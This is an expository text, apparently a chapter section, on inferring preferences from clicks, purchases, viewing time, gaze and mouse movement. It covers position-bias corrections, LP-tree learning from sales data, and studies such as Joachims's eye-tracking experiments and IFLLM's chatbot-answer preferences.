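Real errors probably do less damage than errors chosen by an adversary. If each answer is independently wrong 15% of the time, a vote among 15 neighbours with up to two parents is wrong less than 1% of the time. But neighbouring questions concern the same attribute, so a buyer who thinks an "automatic" is a car that drives itself will answer all 15 wrongly.

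## Turning clicks and purchases into training data

A shop may get a few dozen answers from a customer, but it can record every click that customer makes. The program needs a rule for turning clicks into comparisons, because a customer who clicks hasn't been asked to choose between two cars.

### A click as a choice among what the person saw

A click suggests that a buyer preferred a car to whatever they had just passed over, but it doesn't show how good the car is. The simplest rule, which treats every click as approval, can therefore mislead. People click on the best of what they find, and someone who faces a page of bad cars will probably still open one or two. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) secretly reversed the order of Google's search results and found that people clicked on worse results.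 On average, judges ranked the clicked result 2.45th on the page, compared with 2.10th when the order was normal.

Suppose a dealer's page lists seven cars, and the car buyer clicks on three of them:

| Place | Car | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | expensive electric manual | yes |
| 2 | expensive petrol automatic | |
| 3 | cheap petrol manual | yes |
| 4 | expensive petrol manual | |
| 5 | cheap electric automatic | yes |
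| 6 | cheap petrol automatic | |
| 7 | expensive electric automatic | |

People mostly read a list from top to bottom, so a buyer who clicks on car 3 has probably seen car 2 and decided against it. The rule "click over skipped above" therefore treats each clicked car as preferred to every unclicked car above it. Here it gives three comparisons: 3 over 2, 5 over 2 and 5 over 4. All three fit the buyer's tree, and price alone is enough to order each pair correctly.

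The rule gives no comparisons between the clicked cars, and none for cars 6 and 7, which the buyer may never have reached. It gives no comparisons if the buyer clicks only on the top car.

None of the three comparisons is a swap, because each pair differs in at least two attributes. With 16 binary attributes, only about one in 4,096 random pairs of options is a swap. The real share is probably higher because shops tend to show similar products together. Even so, clicks suit LP-trees better than the CP-net learners that depend on swaps.

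### The eye-tracking experiments

Joachims and colleagues checked the rule in two studies with Cornell undergraduates, who used Google to answer ten questions. Five questions involved finding a particular web page and five involved finding a fact, such as which actor starred in the original *Time Machine* film. The first study had 34 participants, 29 of whom had usable eye-tracking data. The second had 22, 16 of whom had usable data. Each person in the second study was assigned to see Google's results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or in reverse order. None of the participants suspected manipulation.

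The eye-tracking data largely support the assumption behind the rule. Before people clicked on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%, but the fourth only 48%. An unclicked result below a click is therefore much weaker evidence of a preference.

Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked. The table shows how often each rule's comparisons agreed with a judge's, counting only pairs where the judge preferred one result. The examples assume clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, in that order.

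| Rule | Example | First study | Second study | Second study, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click over every skipped result above | 3 over 2, 5 over 2, 5 over 4 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Last click over every skipped result above | 5 over 2, 5 over 4 | 83.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| Click over the result just above, if skipped | 3 over 2, 5 over 4 | 82.3% | 81.6% | 79.5% |
| Click over the result just below, if not clicked | 1 over 2, 3 over 4, 5 over 6 | 84.1% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
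| Later click over earlier click | 3 over 1, 5 over 1, 5 over 3 | 67.2% | 46.9% | 28.6% |

Two judges agreed 89.5% of the time in the first study and 82.5% in the second. "Click over skipped above" therefore predicted a judge's opinion nearly as well as another judge's opinion did. It also remained accurate when the list was in the wrong order.

The fourth rule did best in the first study, but that result is misleading because the rule's comparisons always agree with Google's order, which is usually right. Joachims and colleagues calculate that the rule would score 62.4% even if users blindly clicked the first result every time.

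Searches without clicks, which made up about 40% of searches in the second study, are also informative. When a person then searched again and clicked on a result, the judges preferred that result to the top two results of the failed search 84% of the time. The equivalent in a shop would be a buyer who looks at a page, changes the filters without opening anything, and then clicks on an item.

These percentages may be too high for matters of taste, because the questions had right answers. The judges and the participants were looking for the same thing, whereas two people choosing a car may reasonably disagree. The judges also saw only the summaries, and when judges in the second study ranked the web pages themselves, agreement with the main rule fell from 83.1% to 78.2%. A click on a car listing likewise reflects the photo and headline price more than the car itself, which is one reason to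 look at how long the buyer stays on the page afterwards.

### A rule that always contradicts the list

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that "click over skipped above" can only produce comparisons that go against the order of the list. This is a serious flaw because a program that learns from them tends to reverse the list.

This matters a great deal if the shop sorts its cars by price, cheapest first. Suppose 95 of 100 buyers click only on cheap cars, and five skip the cheap cars and click on an expensive one. The 95 produce no comparisons between a cheap car and an expensive one, because no expensive car is listed above the ones they click. The other five produce several, all in favour of the expensive car. A greedy learner would infer that these customers prefer high prices, and since that preference makes no errors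 on this data, it might well put price at the root.

The program can avoid this by varying the order. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel mention earlier work that swapped neighbouring results at random, which gives reliable comparisons. If car A appears just above car B half the time and just below it the other half, the program can count how often people skip the upper car and click the lower one in each arrangement. Neither car has an advantage, because each is in the lower position equally often.

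### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Another approach is to correct the click counts for position bias, the tendency to notice and click options because of where they are. The usual model assumes that a person clicks on an option only after seeing it, and that its place in the list affects only the chance of being seen:

click rate = chance of being seen × appeal,

where appeal is the share of people who click on the option once they have seen it. Suppose the first car on a page gets clicks from 18% of visitors and the second from 9%. If 90% of visitors see the first car and 30% see the second, the first has an appeal of 18 / 90 = 20% and the second 9 / 30 = 30%. The second car gets half as many clicks but is the more attractive of the two.

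Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel apply the same idea to single clicks, so it works even if no page ever appears twice. Each click counts as 1 divided by the chance that the person saw that position on the page. If 1,000 people visit the page, the first car's 180 clicks count as 200 and the second car's 90 clicks count as 300. People see an option with probability p and each click on it counts as 1/p, so on average the effect of position cancels out (p × 1/p = 1). The method can't correct for an option that nobody sees, because it has no clicks to weight.

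In simulations, extra clicks barely improved a program without the correction, because more data didn't reduce the bias. With the correction, the program came close to the accuracy of one trained on expert judgements, but it did worse than the uncorrected program when there were few clicks. If only 1% of people see an option, the correction counts a single click on it as 100, even if the click was accidental. A common remedy is to set a minimum viewing chance, such as 10%, so that no click counts as more than 10.

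The floor also errs on the safe side, because it raises small viewing chances. Suppose the dealer thinks that 45% of visitors see the second car, when 30% do. The car's estimated appeal falls to 20%, which wrongly makes the two cars equal but still improves on the raw click rates. If the dealer thinks that only 10% see it, the estimate jumps to 90%. In the simulations, too, overestimating small viewing chances did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot.

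People also look at pages differently. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming that all clicks come from an "average" user. A viewing chance of 30% might mean that three visitors in ten always look at the second car and the other seven never do. That average is good enough for estimating the car's general appeal, but a program learning the preferences of one buyer who reads every page to the end shouldn't reweight that buyer's clicks at all.

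### Estimating the viewing chances

Most shops can't track their customers' eyes, so they have to use clicks to estimate how likely customers are to look at each position in a list. The most direct way is to shuffle the list at random. Each position then holds equally good options on average, so any difference in click rates between positions comes from the positions themselves. But shuffling puts more irrelevant results at the top, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) notes.

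Swapping only two options at a time does less damage. If 18% of visitors click a car when it is in first place and 6% click it when it is in fifth, people see fifth place a third as often as first. The program needs only such ratios, because multiplying all the viewing chances by the same number doesn't change which option ranks higher. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel did this for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with a random one from the first 21 places. They estimated that people saw the least visible places about 12% as often as the top one. They then trained a ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks, and it beat the engine's hand-made ranking in a live test.

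Some shops can skip the experiment because their search results change order anyway. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) compares clicks on the same product when it appeared in different positions for the same search. However, a product may have moved for a reason that also affects its clicks, such as a price cut.

A program can sometimes also learn both the viewing chances and the appeal of each option from clicks alone. But if the first car in the example is always listed first and the second always second, their click rates of 18% and 9% fit viewing chances of 90% and 30% just as well as they fit a case where 90% of visitors see both cars and the second has an appeal of only 10%. Collecting more data with the cars in the same order wouldn't show which explanation is right.

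*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) gives the conditions for identifying a closely related model that adds a score for the place to a score for the option. Some options, or similar ones, must appear in more than one place. The places only have to form a chain, with one option that appears both first and second, another that appears both second and third, and so on. This is easier to achieve in models with a few attributes, because two cheap electric automatics count as the same option even if they are different cars.

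They also found a problem that remains when this condition holds. The errors get worse if the model leaves out something people care about and the shop's ranking already takes it into account. Suppose a dealer lists the cars with the best photos first and the model has no attribute for photos. The program may then assume the extra clicks come from the cars' position on the page, overestimate how visible the top of the page is, and score every car that appears there too low.

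### When the correction doesn't help

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested the standard corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which has released more than 1.2 billion search sessions. They found strong position bias, and four methods of measuring it gave similar estimates. The corrections that predict clicks all improved click prediction, but they didn't consistently produce rankings closer to the judgements of experts, who had rated the results of about 7,000 searches.

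The table shows how well language models ranked the results after training on the clicks. The score is higher when relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten, and a random order scores about 6.69.

| How the model learned from clicks | No correction | Dividing by viewing chance | Learning viewing chances jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| results on a page against each other | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

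Dividing by the chance that a result was viewed made both kinds of model worse, and one of them ranked results worse than a random order. Treating the results on a page as competing for the click helped far more than any correction, which fits the idea that a click is a choice among options. But BM25, an old word-matching formula, still ranked the results better than all the click-trained models.

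Hager, Deffayet and colleagues consider several explanations. The experts also rated many poor results that would never have reached the first page, so the models were tested on pages unlike those they were trained on. Baidu's own ranking was already strong, so the models had less to learn. People's behaviour may also be more complicated than the model of seeing and clicking allows.

The experts and the users may instead have wanted different things. That would make the result less damaging for preference learning than it looks, since the aim is to predict the buyer's choice, not an expert's. But nobody has shown that this is the reason, so a shop should check the corrected model against comparisons that customers have stated, rather than assume the correction has worked just because the model predicts clicks better.

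### Rules from ranked lists on a page of rows

Film services and many shops now show a carousel, a page of rows that each scroll sideways, instead of a single list. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) checked whether the assumptions from search results also hold for carousels. They used an existing eye-tracking dataset in which 87 people each saw 30 screens and picked one film from each. Each screen had ten rows of 15 films, with five films per row visible at a time. Removing accidental clicks left 2,375 screens.

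Their first finding was that before people clicked on a film, they had nearly always looked at the visible films in the rows above, but far less at the films in those rows that they had to scroll to see. In the row they clicked, they had looked at almost everything up to the end of the visible group, including films to the right of their choice. A version of "click over skipped above" for carousels should therefore also count the films to the right of the click as skipped, and leave out any that the person never scrolled to.

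Most people also ignored the row titles. On the top row, 91% looked at the first film but only 26% looked at the title. A person who passes over a row called "Comedies" has therefore turned down the five films they saw, but perhaps not comedies in general.

Dividing clicks by the chance that people saw a film assumes that the film's position affects only whether they see it. The rows were in random order, so if that assumption held, people who looked at a film would be equally likely to click on it in any row. In the second column, however, people clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in the top row (74 of 1,880) and 1.3% in the sixth row (16 of 1,226). Even if we knew exactly which films people had seen, the correction would make those in the top row look three times as appealing as those in the sixth.

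Joachims and colleagues had seen something similar in search results, where people looked at the first two results about equally but clicked far more on the first. When the top two were swapped and the judges preferred the second, participants clicked only the first result in ten cases and only the second in seven. The researchers suggest that people trusted Google to put the best result first.

The carousel evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Only two of the five columns that Kang and colleagues tested showed a significant difference. All participants saw the same 30 screens, so each position on the screen held at most 30 different films, and a few popular films in the top row could explain part of the gap. The statistical test doesn't account for this because it treats every look at a film as independent evidence.

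*From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) finds, much as the Baidu work did, that a model can predict clicks well and still be wrong about what people looked at. Starting the model from eye-tracking data made its estimated viewing probabilities much more realistic without making its click predictions worse. For a new page layout, a small eye-tracking study may therefore be more useful than collecting another million clicks.

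### Reading the order of clicks as a ranking

Wei and Liu (2026), in *IncVNM*, propose a rule that gets much more training data from each page. It assumes that a person clicks first on the option they like most, then on the best of the rest, and stops when nothing else interests them. An option clicked earlier is therefore preferred to one clicked later, and the last option clicked is preferred to all those left unclicked.

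Suppose the buyer clicks on cars 3, 1 and 5 of the seven, in that order. The rule ranks car 3 above car 1, car 1 above car 5, and car 5 above each of cars 2, 4, 6 and 7. These six comparisons imply another nine by transitivity, so one page orders 15 of the 21 pairs, whereas "click over skipped above" orders three.

The assumption makes sense only if people look over the whole list before their first click, and in the Google experiments they usually didn't. Before clicking on the first result, people had looked at the second result 57% of the time and the sixth 4% of the time. If the buyer reads from the top and opens each promising car on the way down, the clicks follow the order of the list.

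Joachims and colleagues tested the opposite rule, that people prefer the item they click later to the one they click earlier. Their figures imply that the item clicked earlier was better in 33% of cases in the first study and 53% in the second. When the list was reversed, it was better in 71% of cases, although that figure rests on very few clicks. They suggest that people looked further down the reversed list before choosing, so even their first click was well informed. Wei and Liu's rule may therefore work on a short page that people can take in at a glance. A shop can test this by shuffling the cars on the page. If people still click the same position first, whichever car is there, click order contains little information about their preferences.

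Wei and Liu's own test can't settle this question, because it used a simulated investor who chose among eight stocks at a time and clicked in the way the rule assumes. Their program learned this investor's attitude to risk better than four other methods did, even when half of the click sequences contained an error, such as two clicks in the wrong order. This shows that the method tolerates slips, but not that it can handle the clicks of a person who reads from top to bottom, since those aren't slips.

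### Learning from purchases alone

A sales history often records only what people bought. A car maker's online configurator, for example, lets buyers choose any combination of features, so there is no list of cars that a buyer saw and rejected. Fargier and colleagues designed their LP-tree learner for such data. They assume that people are more likely to buy what they rank higher, so the learner looks for a tree that ranks the sold cars as high as possible on average.

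It builds the tree from the root down, like the learner for comparisons, but it works from sales counts. Their example has 45 sales and two attributes, which could be colour and roof:

| | Sunroof | Plain roof | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Blue | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Grey | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 45 |

The learner orders the values of each attribute by how often they occur. Red comes first with 19 sales, then blue with 15 and grey with 11. A sunroof comes before a plain roof.

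It then has to decide which attribute is more important. If colour is at the root, every red car ranks above every car of another colour, so a red car with a plain roof should sell better than a blue or grey car with a sunroof. In general, let x\* and y\* be the most common values of attributes X and Y, and let N count the sales with a given pair of values. X can be more important than Y only if

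average of N(x\*, y) over all y other than y\* > average of N(x, y\*) over all x other than x\*.

For colour and roof, the left side is 9 and the right side is (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, so colour goes at the root. The finished tree ranks the six kinds of car in order of sales, from 10 down to 5.

If both attributes have only two values, each side of the inequality is a single count. Adding N(x\*, y\*) to both sides gives a comparison of the total sales of x\* and y\*. The more important attribute is therefore the one whose favourite value sells more. If 80% of buyers choose electric cars and 70% choose automatics, fuel ranks above gearbox.

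For binary attributes and a tree without branches or conditions, Fargier and colleagues prove that this gives the best possible average rank. With three attributes, a car's rank starts at 8 and falls by 4 if the car has the favourite value at the root, by 2 if it has the one at the second node and by 1 if it has the one at the third. The average rank is therefore lowest when the most popular favourite is at the root. Finding the tree with the fewest errors on a set of comparisons is NP-complete, but here the program only has to sort a list of counts.

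After placing an attribute, the learner can split the tree into one branch for each value, but only if enough sales remain in every branch. The experiments used a minimum of 20. The 45 cars are too few to meet it, since even the red branch would have only 19, so the tree has a single roof node for all colours.

### The Renault test

Fargier and colleagues tested the learner on 27,088 sales of one type of Renault vehicle, described by 48 mostly binary attributes. They fitted trees to nine tenths of the sales and used the rest to simulate buyers configuring a car, repeating this so that every sale served as a test once. The program went through each test car's attributes in random order. For each attribute, it found the tree's highest-ranked car that matched the choices so far and recommended that car's value for the attribute. It then filled in the buyer's actual choice before moving on.

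With a single tree and one attribute at each node, 78.2% of the recommended values matched the buyer's choice. The best result was 88.0%, with up to three attributes at each node and the sales divided into three groups of similar cars, each with its own tree. Larger nodes also reduced the model from about 2,300 nodes to 90. With five groups, accuracy fell because each tree had fewer sales to learn from.

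These results are good for a program that fills in a form, but they are harder to interpret as a measure of preference. Fargier and colleagues give no simple baseline, such as always recommending the best-selling value, which would do well on any feature where most buyers choose the same value. Car makers also often sell features in packages, so earlier choices may determine some later values, whatever the buyer prefers.

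The test also checks only the top of the ranking, since each recommendation comes from the best car that is still possible. The trees placed the cars that people bought very high, within the top 0.0000007% on average for the best model. But 48 attributes allow at least 2⁴⁸ ≈ 280 trillion combinations, so about two million still rank above the average car sold.

### What sales counts mix up with preference

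Sales depend on what was available, so learning preferences from them requires a record of the stock as well. Suppose a dealer has 200 petrol cars and 40 electric ones, and sells 60 petrol and 30 electric. It sold 30% of its petrol cars and 75% of its electric ones, which suggests that people prefer electric, but a learner that counted only sales would conclude the opposite. Dividing sales by stock is the same correction as dividing clicks by the chance that an item was seen.

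Availability also distorts the order of importance, because the learner treats a one-sided count as a sign that people care about the attribute. If 99% of the cars have an alarm because the factory fits one as standard, the learner puts the alarm at the root of the tree, which then ranks every car with an alarm above every car without one. This is harmless when the program recommends an alarm, but does a lot of harm when it has to choose between a cheap electric car without an alarm and an expensive petrol car with one.

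Advertising has a similar effect. Suppose 60% of buyers choose electric cars and 55% choose automatics, so fuel ranks above gearbox. If a free upgrade raises the share of automatics to 70%, gearbox will rank above fuel even though nobody's preferences have changed.

When buyers differ, the tree can rank first an option that nobody chose. Suppose a third of buyers choose a cheap electric manual, a third a cheap petrol automatic and a third an expensive electric automatic. Two thirds of the cars sold are cheap, two thirds are electric and two thirds are automatic, so the tree puts the cheap electric automatic first. The sales counts are the same whether that car was available all along, which would suggest that no one wanted it, or sold out, in which case it may have been everybody's first choice.

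Learning a separate tree for each group of similar sales helps with this, as it did for Renault. But the program groups cars rather than people, so a buyer who settled for a second choice ends up in the wrong group. People also buy cars too rarely for a program to learn one person's tree from their purchases.

Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini (2014), in *Learning Probabilistic CP-nets from Observations of Optimal Items*, account for differences between buyers by giving each rule of a CP-net a probability. If 80% of the people who bought electric cars took an automatic, then the rule "in an electric car, automatic ≻ manual" holds for a buyer with probability 80%. When a new customer arrives, the program can start from these figures and adjust them. The method assumes that every car sold was its buyer's favourite, a stronger assumption than Fargier and colleagues make.

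Shortages can make sales data more informative. If everyone buys electric cars, their purchases don't show which gearbox they prefer in a petrol car. If electric cars then sell out for a month, that month's petrol car sales reveal this preference. Bigot and colleagues show how to learn from such sales, provided the program knows what was unavailable and people's preferences have stayed the same.

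What sales cannot show is which attribute depends on which. Suppose a dealer sells 100 cars:

| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Electric | 40 | 10 |
| Petrol | 15 | 35 |

The preferred gearbox may depend on the fuel, with 80% of buyers wanting an automatic in an electric car and 30% in a petrol car. Or the preferred fuel may depend on the gearbox, with 73% wanting electric if the car is an automatic and 22% if it is a manual. Both models predict exactly these sales. If the configurator always asks about fuel first, it is reasonable to assume that the gearbox preference depends on the fuel. Otherwise, Bigot and colleagues suggest asking customers which gearbox they would prefer in an electric car and which in a petrol car. If the share who prefer an automatic is the same for both fuels, the gearbox preference doesn't depend on the fuel, so the fuel preference must depend on the gearbox.

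## Using viewing time, gaze and mouse movement

The time a buyer spends on a car's page may reveal more about the car's appeal than the click that opened it. Because viewing time varies, it can also order two cars that the buyer clicked on, which "click over skipped above" leaves unordered.

### Why longer might mean better

People tend to leave a page when reading on no longer seems worth the time. If the buyer spends 90 seconds on one car's page and 30 on another's, the first car probably appeals to them more. This inference holds only if the buyer was reading the whole time, the two pages had about as much to read, and the buyer stayed because of the car's merits rather than its problems.

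The inference also treats interest as if it were preference. A buyer with £15,000 to spend may linger over a £150,000 sports car with no intention of buying it. A program that turned this viewing time into a comparison would learn that the buyer prefers high prices.

Length is the most obvious other cause of long viewing. Someone who watches a 30-second clip to the end but gives up on a ten-minute film after two minutes has spent four times as long on the film. Difficulty also adds time, since a confusing table of finance terms may need a second reading. Slow readers spend longer on everything, so a program that pools several people's times may mostly learn their tastes. The task matters too, because checking a car's boot size takes seconds and choosing between two cars takes minutes. Interruptions such as phone calls can also lengthen the recorded time.

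It is harder to correct for the time buyers spend checking a car before they reject it, because they really are studying the car. A buyer who has almost settled on an electric car might read the small print for four minutes, find that the battery warranty has expired and close the page. Another buyer who already knows the model might reserve the same car in 20 seconds. Correcting for text length or reading speed wouldn't help in either case.

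### The early studies disagree

In *Implicit Interest Indicators* (2001), Claypool, Le and colleagues built a web browser that recorded people's actions on each page and asked them to rate the page as they left. They installed it on about 40 computers in two university labs for about two weeks, and about 80 people used it to view 2,500 pages. They didn't set users a task or tell them the purpose of the experiment. Time on the page and scrolling increased with stated interest, but the number of mouse clicks did not.

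Brown and Claypool's *Curious Browsers*, a set of slides on the same study, reports a median time of 13.4 seconds for the lowest of the five ratings and 26.8 seconds for the highest. It also reports that time or scrolling predicted a person's rating with about 70% accuracy, but it counts a prediction as wrong only if it missed by more than two points. A program that always predicts 3 would never be wrong by that measure, so the 70% means very little, and the steady rise in the medians is better evidence.

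*Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005) also found a link, this time in a workplace. The study covered 146 people over six weeks, according to *Improving Web Searches*, a page in a LibreTexts statistics textbook. The best models of whether someone was satisfied with a page combined clicks, time, and how the person left the page or ended the search. *Learning User Interaction Models for Predicting Web Search Result Preferences* (Agichtein, Brill and colleagues, 2006) summarises the study as finding that clicks were the most important single measure and that adding viewing time improved on clicks alone.

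Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, found no general relationship between how long people viewed a page and how useful they rated it. They gave seven doctoral students laptops that logged everything they did for 14 weeks. Each week the students assigned some of the pages they had visited to their own tasks, such as "shopping" or "dissertation", and rated how useful each page had been for its task, from 1 to 7. Viewing time was related to usefulness for only one student, but it differed by task for five. One student, for example, spent significantly longer on news pages than on shopping pages.

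The studies probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Claypool and colleagues asked about interest, while Kelly and Belkin asked about usefulness, and a weather forecast can be useful after five seconds of viewing. Kelly and Belkin were also less likely to detect a relationship if there was one. Their logging software kept failing, so they could use only 58% of the viewing times, and their statistical test treated the seven ratings as unordered groups, which makes a steady rise harder to detect.

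Even when viewing time is linked to interest, it can be of little use for comparing a single pair of pages. In Kelly and Belkin's data, a typical visit lasted about 12 seconds, roughly two thirds lasted between 3 and 55 seconds, and the natural logarithm of the time had a standard deviation of 1.52. In Claypool and colleagues' study, the highest-rated pages had twice the median viewing time of the lowest-rated. If the log times at each rating in that study also had a standard deviation of 1.52, the difference in log time between one page of each kind would have a mean of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.52 × √2 ≈ 2.15. The highest-rated page would then get the longer visit only 63% of the time.

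Some of that spread comes from differences between people and tasks, and a program can partly correct for them. If this halved the standard deviation, the 63% would rise to 74%. White and Kelly (2006) tried such corrections in programs that count a page as relevant if the person views it for longer than a threshold. They tailored the threshold to the task, the user or both. *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features* reports that tailoring it to the task improved the results.

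### Satisfied and disappointed people can stop at the same place

Scrolling depth, the number of items a person looks at before stopping, is just as ambiguous as viewing time. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a person who goes down a ranked list one item at a time. Looking at an item takes some effort, shows how good the item is, and changes the person's estimate of the rest of the page. The person stops when the best option so far, including whatever is available elsewhere, is sufficiently better than that estimate.

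A buyer can therefore stop after the first car for two opposite reasons. If the car is excellent, the buyer is unlikely to find a better one further down. If it is dreadful, the buyer concludes that the rest of the page is probably poor too and goes to another dealer. If it is mediocre, the buyer has neither reason to stop and keeps scrolling. Some buyers also trust the list so much that they never meant to look past the first car, whatever it was like.

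Among people who stop, the share who are disappointed depends on what they could get elsewhere. In one of Ma's examples, a person expects items on the page to score 0 on average and the first item to score 0.3, and has an option worth −0.5 elsewhere. Under a simplified stopping rule that takes only the next item into account, the person stops after the first item if it scores above 1.83 (probability 14%) or below −2.83 (probability 1%). If the option elsewhere is worth 0.5 instead, the upper limit stays the same, but the lower one rises to −0.83, and the probability of leaving disappointed rises to 21%. Most people who stop after one item are satisfied in the first case and disappointed in the second, but satisfied and disappointed visits leave the same record.

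A purchase or booking separates the two, because it shows what the person chose. If the buyer looks at five cars and buys the third, the program can infer that the buyer prefers it to each of the other four. If the buyer leaves without buying, they probably preferred an alternative elsewhere to all five, although car buyers often come back a week later. Ma also accepts a long read as evidence of a choice, but a long read has all the problems of viewing time.

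Data on how far people read down a list can still be useful in large amounts. Someone who reaches the fifth item can't have found any of the first four good enough to settle for, or bad enough to make them leave the page. Ma used such constraints to train a ranking on the Baidu search data, and it matched the experts' judgements more closely than comparable rankings trained on clicks. Under the model, a better list also produces less data, because people who trust the top item don't look at the others.

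### Producing comparisons from viewing times

Agichtein and colleagues treat each measure of behaviour as the sum of a background level, which people show whatever the result, and a part that depends on how relevant the result is. They subtract the expected value to isolate the second part, and calculate this deviation for both clicks and viewing time. For clicks, they predict a preference only when one result's deviation exceeds another's by some margin. A larger margin gives fewer but more accurate comparisons.

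A program can apply the same idea to one person's viewing times:

1. Remove idle time, such as periods when the page is in the background or the person hasn't touched the mouse or keyboard for a minute.
2. Divide the remaining time by the time this person usually takes for a page of that length.
3. Compare only options that the person viewed in the same session, when the task was probably the same.
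4. Discard a pair unless one result is at least 1.5 times the other.

The program uses ratios because viewing times are very skewed. A ten-second difference matters a lot between visits of 5 and 15 seconds, but very little between visits of 200 and 210 seconds. The factor of 1.5 is an example, and a shop should choose its own by checking the comparisons against customers' stated answers.

Suppose the car buyer usually spends 10 seconds per 100 words and opens three listings in one session:

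| Car | Words | Time on page | Idle | Time left | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expensive petrol automatic | 1,000 | 190 s | 90 s | 100 s | 100 s | 1.0 |
| cheap petrol manual | 300 | 60 s | 0 s | 60 s | 30 s | 2.0 |
| expensive petrol manual | 400 | 44 s | 0 s | 44 s | 40 s | 1.1 |

The expensive automatic comes first by a wide margin in raw time, and it stays first when idle time is removed. After the adjustment for length, the cheap manual comes first, because the buyer spent twice as long on it as expected. The program records that the buyer prefers the cheap manual to each of the other two cars, and both comparisons agree with the buyer's tree. It discards the comparison between the two expensive cars because their adjusted times, 1.1 and 1.0, are too close.

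The buyer's usual reading pace does not affect these comparisons, because halving it would double all three expected times and halve all three ratios, leaving their order unchanged. The personal average matters when a program pools several people's times or uses a fixed threshold, as White and Kelly's programs did.

The length adjustment matters much more, and it can be wrong. If this buyer never reads past the first screen, all three listings have the same expected time, and the expensive automatic then ranks first, with 100 seconds against 60. *Independent Study Report*, a student's review of this research, says Miller and colleagues found that the time people spent on news articles was related to their ratings but not to the articles' length. A program should therefore check whether a person's viewing times rise with length before dividing by it.

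Removing idle time may also matter less than it seems. *Implicit Indicators for Interesting Web Pages* (2005) checked whether people were looking at the screen and found that time on the page was related to interest either way. How a program measures time probably matters more. When Kelly and Belkin's software failed, they tried to estimate viewing times from page requests at a proxy server. For the 2,776 visits they had timed both ways, the two measurements were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.013).

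In Agichtein and colleagues' tests, on 3,500 queries and over 120,000 searches, "click over skipped above" agreed with judges on 63% of the pairs it ordered. A model trained on clicks, viewing times and other browsing data exceeded 70% when it made predictions only for the searches where its confidence was highest. However, the model also learned from judges' ratings, and it averaged the behaviour of everyone who made the same search, which is less noisy than one buyer's viewing times will be.

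### Mouse and gaze while reading chatbot answers

Viewing time can't show which of two options on the same screen a person is looking at. Chatbot users also rarely click on anything, and only 1–3% give a thumbs up or down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether mouse movements and gaze could reveal users' preferences instead.

The IFLLM dataset covers 1,336 tasks done by crowd workers. Of the 83 workers recruited, 59 were kept after a check on the quality of their work. They chose topics unfamiliar to them, asked a chatbot at least three questions about each, and judged the answers. In 641 tasks they saw one answer at a time, and in 695 they saw two answers from different language models side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the worker's own webcam to estimate where they were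 looking.

The researchers then trained models to predict which of the two answers a worker preferred:

| Information used | Accuracy on the 695 pairs |
|---|---|
| text of the question and answers | 55% |
| text features and gaze | 61% |
| text features and mouse | 63% |
| text features, gaze and mouse | 64% |

Guessing would score 50%. The most useful measurements included how long people spent on each answer and how far they read, since people tended to finish the answers they liked. With 695 pairs, the margin of error is a few percentage points, so the gain from 55% to 64% is clear, but the gain from adding gaze to the mouse data could be due to chance.

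The 64% accuracy is probably somewhat too high because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the pairs, including those they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Some measurements also cover the time when workers were marking their judgements, so they may partly record the act of answering.

Gaze was more useful for short answers and mouse movement for long ones. People can read a short answer without touching the mouse, so the pointer may be anywhere. To read a long answer, they have to move the pointer into its text box and scroll, and the pointer then follows their reading. The same should be true of long car listings, in which case a shop would not need a camera to track gaze. Gaze seemed to make results worse when Chang and colleagues later used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Predictions from text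 and mouse data improved the models' answers by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, but adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19.

### Forced judgements and privacy

The workers had to judge every answer before they could ask the next question, so they probably compared the two answers more carefully than someone who just wants to learn about a topic. In everyday use, the link between how people read answers and which ones they like could be weaker.

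Workers had to pick an answer even when they had no preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who were allowed to call two chatbot replies "about the same" did so for 18% of pairs. If workers here chose at random on 18% of pairs, a perfect model would score only 91%, and an accuracy of 64% would mean about 67% accuracy on the pairs where workers had a preference. So forced choices explain only a small part of the errors.

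In the tasks that showed one answer at a time, workers rarely changed their rating from one answer to the next, so the researchers added a question that made them choose between the current answer and the previous one. They chose the current one 70% of the time. Later answers may have been better, but workers may also have favoured whichever answer was in front of them. The researchers discarded some of these judgements to balance the two choices, leaving 248 for the test. The 63% accuracy they report for these judgements is therefore weaker evidence than the result for the side-by-side pairs.

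Recording this behaviour is intrusive. Chang and colleagues' participants consented to it, kept their heads inside a frame on the screen and left their webcams on while they read. The researchers stored no video and removed the participants' identities before releasing the data. Kelly and Belkin's study was more intrusive, because the students' laptops logged every keystroke and every page they visited for a semester, and the students had no access to the logging software.

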